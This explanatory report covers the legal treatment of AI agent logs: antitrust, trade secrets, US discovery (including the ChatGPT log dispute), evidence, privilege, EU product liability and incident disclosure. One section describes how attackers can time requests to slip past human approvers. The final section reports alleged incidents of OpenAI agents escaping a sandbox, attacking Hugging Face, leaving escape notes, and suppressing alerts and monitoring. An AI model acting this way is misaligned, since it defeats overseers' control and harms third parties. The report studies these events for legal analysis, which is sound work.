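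Exchanging prices can also be illegal. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the data company Agri Stats recruited the largest US meat processors to send it sensitive data, and returned detailed reports on prices, margins, stocks and operations. The department and several states alleged that these reports raised the price of chicken, pork and turkey and reduced output.

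Agri Stats replied that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price rises, that its reports did not disclose actual prices, and that such comparisons can make firms more efficient. The court declined to rule for the company without a trial, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The case would have been the first federal enforcement trial in decades to focus on information exchange.

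Instead, the parties settled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* announced the proposed terms in May 2026, which a judge still had to approve. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) reports that the terms limit the data Agri Stats can collect and require it to offer the data to meat buyers as well as processors. The second condition reflects how information can help whichever side of a market has it. Because there was no trial, companies still don't know how much evidence of higher prices a court would have required.

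Official guidance is also missing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists data sharing and algorithmic pricing among the topics. They were still working on the replacement in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). The agencies have also withdrawn their policy statements for health care (American Action Forum, *Comments for the Record*). Many companies had relied on those statements for a rule of thumb that price surveys were fairly safe if a third party ran them, the data was over three months old, and each figure combined data from at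 least five firms.

For some exchanges of information, EU law is stricter because the authorities need not prove any effect on the market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors classify some exchanges, such as telling a rival about planned prices, as restrictions "by object", which require no such proof. Agri Stats could not defend itself against this kind of charge by arguing that there is no evidence of higher prices. The trade secrets directive leaves these competition rules unchanged.

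Releasing one old transcript would probably not break these rules. The manufacturer buys from the three suppliers rather than competing with them, and publishing a record to explain an error is not an agreement to fix prices. The risk would be greater if the manufacturer regularly published current quotes with the suppliers' cooperation. It would also be greater if competing manufacturers pooled their agents' logs to study failures, since each could then see what the others pay. They could share accounts of what went wrong but leave out current prices, which researchers studying the failures would rarely need.

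### Why developers guard the chain of thought

The developer's main commercial worry is that rivals will train on its model's reasoning. A company can train a model to imitate the output of a better one, a method called distillation. A chain of thought is more useful for this than an answer alone because it also shows the intermediate steps. A rival that collected enough of this reasoning could reproduce some of the model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it named competitive advantage as one of several reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought from users.

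Trade secret law would offer a developer limited protection once the text was public. The US statute and the EU directive both allow people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully, although under the directive a contract can forbid it. A developer can ban distillation in its terms of service, but the ban would be difficult to enforce against an unknown company abroad, so keeping the text hidden is more reliable.

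This is a good reason not to publish millions of chains of thought, but a much weaker reason to withhold short excerpts or to keep the full text from an investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts in its public report on the Hugging Face attack. A rival could hardly train a useful model on a hundred excerpts, although a few of them might reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models. Outsiders cannot judge how strong that concern was without seeing the withheld text.

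### What approval records show an attacker

An auditor at the manufacturer needs to know who approved each order, but an attacker could use the same records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes several attacks on the people who approve agents' actions. Some systems carry out a request automatically if nobody answers in time. If the limit is two hours, an attacker can submit a harmful request on Friday evening and have it go through before anyone returns on Monday. An attacker can also wait for a busy period, when reviewers approve requests without reading them.

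Someone planning such an attack has to know who approves what, how long they take and what happens when they are away. The bearings transcript shows that orders above €10,000 need a buyer's approval, that this buyer took about 18 minutes to give it, and that the agent placed the order five seconds later. A few months of such entries would reveal the buyers' working hours and holidays, and which of them approves fastest. When several agents share the work, the log also shows which one can pay invoices, which can change a supplier's bank details, and which acts on another's requests without a check.

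Nguyen and colleagues' list contains plausible attacks rather than recorded ones. They had an AI model generate about 1,700 possible threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and an expert reviewed them. They also scored 16 security frameworks against a shorter list of 193 threats. Data leakage was one of the two areas the frameworks covered worst, which suggests a company could follow a standard checklist and still overlook what its approval records reveal.

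### Confidentiality claims that go too far

A company can use any of these arguments to keep an embarrassing log private. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) argues that companies have used Exemption 4 this way to hide damaging information. She says the *Argus Leader* ruling made this easier and has frustrated journalists and watchdog groups trying to expose environmental harm, health risks and failures of government oversight. She sees more promise in two later appeals court decisions that read the exemption more narrowly.

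The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2023) considered a case about withholding the identity of a supplier, one of the items in the table above. The Federal Bureau of Prisons had bought pentobarbital for executions, and a watchdog group asked for the purchase records. The bureau released some but withheld anything that could identify the companies in its supply chain, citing Exemption 4. A district court accepted the bureau's justification, but the appeals court found it inadequate and sent the case back.

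Courts have ruled both for and against disclosure in other cases. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld an order to give journalists several years of records on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces. In August 2026, a district court let the Department of Agriculture withhold parts of two documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a climate-friendly beef label. One was an accounting method and the other a production plan, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The court found that rivals could have used them, and it may well have been right, but the ruling also prevents shoppers and campaigners from fully checking the calculations behind the label.

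These cases show that companies and agencies sometimes claim more secrecy than the law allows, but not how often such claims conceal misconduct. That is hard to measure because outsiders cannot examine the withheld material when a claim succeeds.

Trade secret law has some limits. In the US, the owner has to prove that information meets the definition, and marking a whole transcript "confidential" does not prove this. The EU directive excludes trivial information. It also protects people who disclose a trade secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided they acted to protect the general public interest. Employees may still be reluctant to rely on this exception, because they have to decide alone whether a court would agree that it applies.

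The manufacturer could apply a similar rule to its own log by asking anyone who wants an entry withheld to say who owns it and what harm its release would cause. Supplier B could easily do this for its price. If the same email also contained a hidden instruction telling AI agents to prefer supplier B, B would find it much harder to name a legitimate interest in keeping the instruction secret.

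## When a court orders a company to hand over its logs

A confidentiality agreement will not usually let the manufacturer refuse a US court's demand for its purchasing agent's transcripts. Suppose supplier C, an American company, sues the manufacturer in a US federal court for $200,000. C claims that the agent spent months telling supplier B what C had quoted, so that B could undercut it. The transcripts would show whether this happened, but they would also show C what B charges.

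### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts its own case. The duty to keep that evidence begins earlier, when a company should know that the evidence may matter in a future lawsuit. The company must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy it. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. If C's lawyer sends a letter threatening to sue in April and C sues in September, the manufacturer's hold should start in April at the latest.

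After suing, C asks for the transcripts in writing. The manufacturer has to produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include a log that a software supplier stores on its behalf. The manufacturer can object under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which limits discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A judge decides what is proportional by considering factors such as the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

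The manufacturer would have a strong objection if C asked for everything. Six months of the log covers about 364,000 runs. At the $12.66 per transcript that Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators, reviewing them would cost about $4.6 million, or 23 times what C is claiming. If only 3,000 of the runs involved C, reviewing those would cost about $38,000, and a judge would be much more likely to order the manufacturer to hand them over.

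The manufacturer could also have an AI model pick out the relevant transcripts. In June 2026, the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* treated review by generative AI like older forms of computer-assisted review, according to ComplexDiscovery's guide to AI evidence, *When the agent becomes a witness*. The judge refused to order further checks on the AI review's accuracy because nobody had shown a specific fault in what LinkedIn handed over.

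A judge can keep B's prices confidential with a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. A common version lets C's outside lawyers and experts, but not its own staff, read the prices. Such an order is usually a better solution to a confidentiality problem than withholding the transcript.

If the manufacturer has lost some of the transcripts, Rule 37(e) covers any electronic records that it should have preserved, lost because it failed to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that disobeys a court order can be penalised under Rule 37(b), which doesn't require that intent.

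### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The best-known US dispute over AI logs concerns chatbot conversations rather than agent activity. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build ChatGPT, and several other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

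#### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, at first refused. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted conversations instead, and "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not".

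Wang (2025) still had no clear answer on 13 May 2025, when she ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. She rejected the request three days after her first order because OpenAI was assuming that the deleted conversations were like the rest. At the January hearing, she had imagined a user who got around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit, and deleted the evidence. If many users did this, even a huge sample of the remaining conversations would understate the copying. She left open whether preserving everything was proportional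 and invited both sides to suggest something narrower.

OpenAI (2025) took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, on 3 June, but the order remained in force until the two sides compromised. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the publishers listed, most of them apparently news sites.

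OpenAI presented the dispute as a defence of its users' privacy in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). For more than four months, deleting a conversation did not have the effect users would expect. The compromise shows that a narrower order was possible, but it came too late for the conversations already in storage.

#### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also had to obtain logs that OpenAI had kept. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering two years, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step.

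OpenAI agreed to de-identify the sample by removing names and other details that could reveal who the users were. But it proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on 24 November, that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about copied outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. In December, OpenAI also challenged an order to give the same logs to a second group of plaintiffs, who were suing as a class.

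Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. A district judge does not decide such a question afresh, and according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He gave three main reasons:

- Conversations that copy nothing can still be relevant. OpenAI's defence is that its use of the articles is "fair use", which US copyright law permits, and ordinary conversations may support that defence.
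- The privacy interest was weaker than OpenAI claimed. It had relied on a case about secret wiretaps, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Stein distinguished people recorded without their knowledge from users who had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.
- OpenAI had cited no case that required a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

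The first reason matters most to anyone who keeps a large log. OpenAI's proposed search would have been much more private, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent to find every copied passage, and they could not have seen how people normally use ChatGPT. The second reason is less satisfying because, although users gave their conversations to OpenAI, few would have expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive them. De-identification and access controls provided most of the users' protection. OpenAI says the controls prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

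De-identification then caused another dispute. OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

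The publishers say that OpenAI also replaced more than a million of the conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched pages from the web.

#### The motion for sanctions

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Both dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that Wang also found that the employee who testified for OpenAI about such matters was not properly prepared, and that his answers and his lawyers'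 objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered a second round of questions.

On 9 July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles, although it already had tools to do so. They also allege that by June 2023 it had a de-identified collection of 78 million conversations. But in a sworn statement in August 2025, the same employee said that 20 million was far more than he had ever processed with OpenAI's de-identification tool. The publishers also say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after they sued and kept deleting them after Wang's order.

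In their motion, the news outlets ask the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. They also ask for the jury to be told of these findings, and for their legal costs. In *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, O'Brien and Noveck (2026) describe the motion as an escalation of the dispute.

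These are one side's accusations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. The motion still appears undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the court had not ruled on fair use either.

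### What carries over to AI agents

An operator of agents could face most of the same demands. A judge could order the operator to stop deleting transcripts and refuse to let it decide alone which ones are relevant. In the manufacturer's case, runs in which the agent kept C's quote secret would help the manufacturer show that any leak was a rare mistake. To use those runs, the manufacturer would have to let C's lawyers see how it had chosen them.

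Sampling is less useful for agent logs. The publishers wanted to know how common copying was among billions of conversations, which can be estimated from a good random sample. C would want to find every run in which the agent revealed C's price, and a sample would miss most of them. It would be better to search all the messages the agent sent to B for C's name and prices, then read the transcripts of the matching runs. C might still ask for a random sample of the other runs to check whether the search missed leaks that were worded differently.

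Agent logs are also harder to de-identify than chats. A chat with the user's name removed can still show that ChatGPT copied an article, but C's lawyers need to know which supplier received which price. The manufacturer could replace employees' names with consistent codes and leave the suppliers' names. The manufacturer would then depend on the protective order to keep B's prices from C's staff.

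Stein's point about voluntary disclosure may not fully apply either. B sent its quotes voluntarily, but under a contract that limited their use. Many such contracts require the company to warn the other party before making a legally required disclosure. The manufacturer should therefore tell B about C's request early enough for B to ask the judge for protection. ChatGPT's users had no comparable chance to object individually.

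Finally, OpenAI held the ChatGPT logs itself, but several companies may hold parts of an agent's record and delete them on different schedules. C could demand records directly from the other companies, but by then a log that is deleted after 30 days might be gone.

### Whether a log can prove what an agent did

Material that a company must hand over in discovery is not automatically admissible at trial. Whoever offers a transcript as evidence must authenticate it by giving the court enough reason to find that it is what they say it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets them authenticate a computer's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing, so an engineer may not have to testify.

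The manufacturer could probably meet this undemanding test for the bearings transcript by showing how its software records each tool call and protects the entries from changes. A log that omits the model version or keeps only one request in 100 would be easier to challenge. As of late August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first court order that directly addresses the authentication of an agent's log.

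The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can question the person who made the statement. But the rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay. Courts would probably treat "Order accepted" the same way if a supplier's computer produced it.

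A transcript also contains many human statements. If B's salesperson wrote in an email that the agent had revealed C's quote, C would need a hearsay exception or some other basis for using the email to prove that the agent had done so. The business records exception could help with entries that the manufacturer makes routinely, although the other side can challenge it by showing that the source or recording method is untrustworthy.

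Gaps or altered entries can be grounds for that challenge. The records of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had missing stretches and entries that agents had altered. A judge might still admit such records, but a jury could reasonably give them less weight. Even a complete record may not show what a lawyer wants to prove. The bearings transcript shows when a buyer approved the order, but not how long the buyer looked at it first.

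When an agent's log is incomplete, the best remedy is a second record that someone else controls, which can still settle what the agent did. If the manufacturer's log has no message revealing C's price, B's email server might confirm that there was none, or might contain the missing message. The parties could also compare the log with bank payments and delivery notes.

#### Whether the agent's reasoning proves its motive

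Suppose the transcript contains the sentence "Telling B about C's offer should get us a lower price." The transcript is good evidence that the model generated this text before it wrote to B, but weaker evidence that the text explains the message. Anthropic learned this when it withdrew its first account of what Claude had believed.

The sentence could be very damaging to the manufacturer even if the reasoning was not faithful. If similar sentences had appeared in the log for months and an automated reviewer had flagged them, C could argue that the manufacturer knew about the problem or should have known. That argument depends on what people did with the warnings.

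The hearsay rule offers little protection against a model's unreliable reasoning, because it covers only statements made by people. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence, 707, would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The proposal was still unsettled in August 2026. It seems to suit an automated reviewer's conclusion that "the agent favoured B" better than a simple entry recording an order.

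### Whether privilege protects conversations with AI

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", the material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on whether these rules covered someone's use of a chatbot.

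In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to work out his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither rule applied. Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms gave the defendant little reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. The judge suggested that the answer might be different if they had.

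In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The court held that her preparation was work product and that she had not given up the protection by typing it into ChatGPT. It regarded AI programs as tools rather than people to whom she had disclosed her thoughts.

The facts explain some of the difference. Warner represented herself, whereas Heppner had lawyers but was working without their direction. The courts also disagreed about what it means to share information with an AI company. Neither decision binds other courts, so people preparing for a lawsuit can't safely assume that their chats are private.

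Neither decision would help the manufacturer withhold its purchasing transcripts, because its agent was buying parts, not preparing for a lawsuit. If the manufacturer's lawyers later had an AI model analyse those transcripts for C's case, their instructions and the analysis might be protected. But the original transcripts would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them.

### Disclosure under EU product liability law

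Many EU countries have nothing as broad as US discovery, but the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives injured people a way to obtain a company's records. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software and AI systems. Only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files, so C could not use it to recover lost sales.

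A person injured when one of the manufacturer's machines failed might be able to obtain the purchasing agent's transcript. If there were signs that a bearing had caused the failure, the transcript could show whether the agent had ordered the wrong type. Under Article 9, the injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs that evidence for its defence.

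Article 9 addresses both the sensitivity and the size of logs. National courts must consider the confidentiality interests of everyone involved, including third parties such as B, and must be able to take specific measures to protect trade secrets during the case. They must also be able to order a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A court could therefore ask the manufacturer for a readable account of the bearings order along with the 150,000-token transcript. The claimant would still need some access to the transcript to check that account.

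Article 10 gives the manufacturer a reason to cooperate. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. But if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer intended to hide anything, whereas a US party must show intent to get the harshest measures under Rule 37(e). The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

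The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, but the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. Handing over a log that nobody can interpret may therefore not protect the manufacturer from liability. Article 9 covers only evidence "at its disposal", so it is less clear what happens when a company has already deleted the log under an ordinary schedule.

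EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through national legislation, so it matters to a claimant whether the country where they are suing has done this. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that deadline, while older products remain under the previous rules, so courts may take some years to settle what Article 9 means for agent logs.

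### Preparing before anyone sues

A company has the most freedom to delete transcripts before it has reason to expect a lawsuit. A written retention schedule helps it show that a missing transcript was deleted routinely. For each type of record, the schedule should state how long the company keeps it, why, and who can suspend deletion.

A deletion schedule can do more harm than good if the company doesn't follow it. If the manufacturer's policy is to delete logs after six months but its backups last for three years, it may have to search the backups, and may have told its suppliers something untrue. If it shortens the period from six months to 30 days just after C's lawyer writes, a judge could see the change as an attempt to destroy evidence. The riskiest failure may be that the lawyers announce a hold but an automatic process keeps deleting logs.

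The manufacturer should therefore prepare and test a technical procedure for the hold. When C complains, an engineer should be able to copy every run involving C, along with the model version, the approvals and the emails, to separate storage within hours. The contract should require the software supplier to do the same for any part of the record it stores. If nothing else in the log is relevant, the manufacturer can then let the rest expire as usual.

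A hold can fail by being too narrow. If the manufacturer saves only the runs in which C quoted, it could lose later messages in which the agent mentioned C's price to B. A hold on everything avoids this, but it keeps large amounts of unrelated personal data and supplier information, which a thief or another litigant could then obtain. A broad hold also tends to stay in place because no one wants to be responsible for ending it too soon. The manufacturer should record why it chose the scope, review it as the claims become clearer, and end the hold when the case is over.

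Before the manufacturer tells a judge that a search is impossible or would take months, its lawyers should also ask the engineers who search the log for faults every week what they can do. Whatever the court decides about the accusations against OpenAI, the dispute shows how much can depend on whether a company can search its own logs.

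## Liability from disclosing logs and incidents voluntarily

Suppose the manufacturer discovers the leak itself, and nobody has sued. An automated reviewer flags a message in which the purchasing agent told supplier B what supplier C had quoted. A search of the log finds eleven more, and C suspects nothing. The manufacturer could tell C, publish an account so that other companies can check their own agents, or keep quiet. Its lawyers would probably worry about telling C or the public, because either disclosure could give someone grounds for a lawsuit or the evidence to win one.

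### Four ways that disclosure can lead to a claim

A disclosure can break a duty to a third party. If the manufacturer published the twelve transcripts in full, it would reveal B's prices, and B could sue for breach of its confidentiality agreement. This risk is the easiest to avoid, because a useful account of the leak can leave out the prices.

A disclosure can also show what the company knew. Suppose the published account says that the automated reviewer flagged the first message in March and that nobody looked at the flag until August. C could use this to argue that the manufacturer was negligent from March onwards. The hearsay rule would not keep it out, because US courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it.

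Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was negligent before making it. But many courts have refused to extend this protection to the internal report explaining why the improvement was needed, so a company takes less legal risk by fixing an agent than by writing down what was wrong with it.

The disclosure may also contradict something the company said earlier. If the manufacturer tells suppliers on its website that it never shares their quotes, its account of the leak would show that this was false. A supplier could then claim that the manufacturer had misled it into quoting. Listed companies face similar claims from shareholders when bad news contradicts an earlier statement and the share price falls.

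Finally, a disclosure can bring claims from people who didn't know they had been harmed, as C would learn of the harm from the manufacturer's letter. On 26 November 2025, OpenAI told users about a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed OpenAI's web traffic, in which hackers had obtained names, email addresses and other details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a California resident sued both companies on 1 December.

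#### Whether candour brings more claims

Hospitals have more experience than AI companies with liability after voluntary disclosure. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may have caused only part of the decline, but it was not followed by the surge in lawsuits that a cautious lawyer might have predicted.

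*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found less encouraging results for state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. These laws did not reduce malpractice claims overall, and doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to be sued. One explanation is that an apology alerts patients to an error they would otherwise have missed.

The Michigan hospitals offered money as well as an explanation, which may account for the difference. C might likewise accept a prompt letter that offered to cover its losses, but call its lawyer if it received only an admission. The comparison is limited because patients often have a continuing relationship with a hospital, while many people harmed by an AI agent have never dealt with its operator.

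### The legal action against OpenAI

OpenAI published far more about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face than any law appears to have required, and several states then took action against the company. This order of events is only limited evidence that the publications caused the states' actions, but a developer's lawyers could easily conclude that they did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an automated attacker has broken into its systems |
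| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| 3 August | The attorneys general of 15 states ask OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena, a legal demand for records |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed report; METR's independent report also appears in August |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| 30 September | California serves its subpoena |
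| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret for long. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to the FBI. If OpenAI had said nothing on 21 July, investigators might still have traced the attack to the company, which would then have had to explain its silence.

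#### The letter and Alabama's subpoena

In their letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues linked to their sources. They took the account of the test from OpenAI's announcement and press coverage, the figure of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" from Hugging Face's technical report, and several alleged warning signs from Reuters. One alleged sign was that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

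The letter lists eleven categories of material for OpenAI to preserve, several of them in the company's own words. For example, OpenAI had mentioned cases in which its models found and used exposed credentials on other public services, and the attorneys general asked for everything relating to those cases. They also quoted OpenAI's description of its hacking tests when they told it to stop running them. Even a short announcement can thus show an investigator what to ask for. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect any employee who reported wrongdoing.

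The attorneys general treated the volume of OpenAI's records as a warning sign, quoting Reuters' sources as saying that the company's tests "generate such enormous amounts of data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up". A company that blames a missed incident on the size of its log may strengthen the case against itself by showing that it chose to run more agents than it could watch.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The announcement came two days before OpenAI's detailed report, so the report cannot have prompted the subpoena.

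#### Where California's allegations come from

California acted after the detailed reports. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state announced its formal investigation in September and served the subpoena on the 30th. The lawsuit followed less than seven weeks later, accusing OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the whole community.

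The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads its facts "on information and belief", and no court has yet tested them. Its introduction rarely names a source, but most of the main allegations match information that was already public.

| Allegation | Where the information had appeared |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 separate actions | Hugging Face's announcement and technical report |
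| About 1,200 agents used a message board and 700 joined the attack | METR's report, which relied on OpenAI's transcripts |
| OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's own account, and press reports in July |
| Agents took control of some of OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI's August report |
| Agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | A disclosure by OpenAI in October |
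| OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the weeks before | Partly Reuters' reporting in July |
| OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight | OpenAI's earlier public statements |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests | OpenAI's answers to the attorney general |

The state could have described the break-in and its effects on Hugging Face without OpenAI's help, but it would have known much less about how the agents cooperated, what they did inside OpenAI and how they interfered with monitoring. OpenAI's disclosures probably made the complaint stronger and more detailed, but there would very likely have been an investigation without them.

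OpenAI's earlier promises may have done it more legal damage than its reports. California says the company assured the public that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments while its agents were escaping those environments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Without those promises, California could still argue that the tests were dangerous, but it would have a weaker case that OpenAI deceived anyone.

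California seeks up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would be at most $400,000. Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge counted misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products individually. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

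#### Accusations that OpenAI disclosed too little

Much of the complaint criticises OpenAI for withholding information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third of the number it gave investigators. Once both numbers were public, the difference became a separate accusation, although the other incidents may have been minor or the two counts may use different definitions.

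The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The California Attorney General says OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons, such as protecting third parties or limiting an overly broad demand, but many redactions together may look evasive even if the company can defend each one.

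In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The spokesperson also complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

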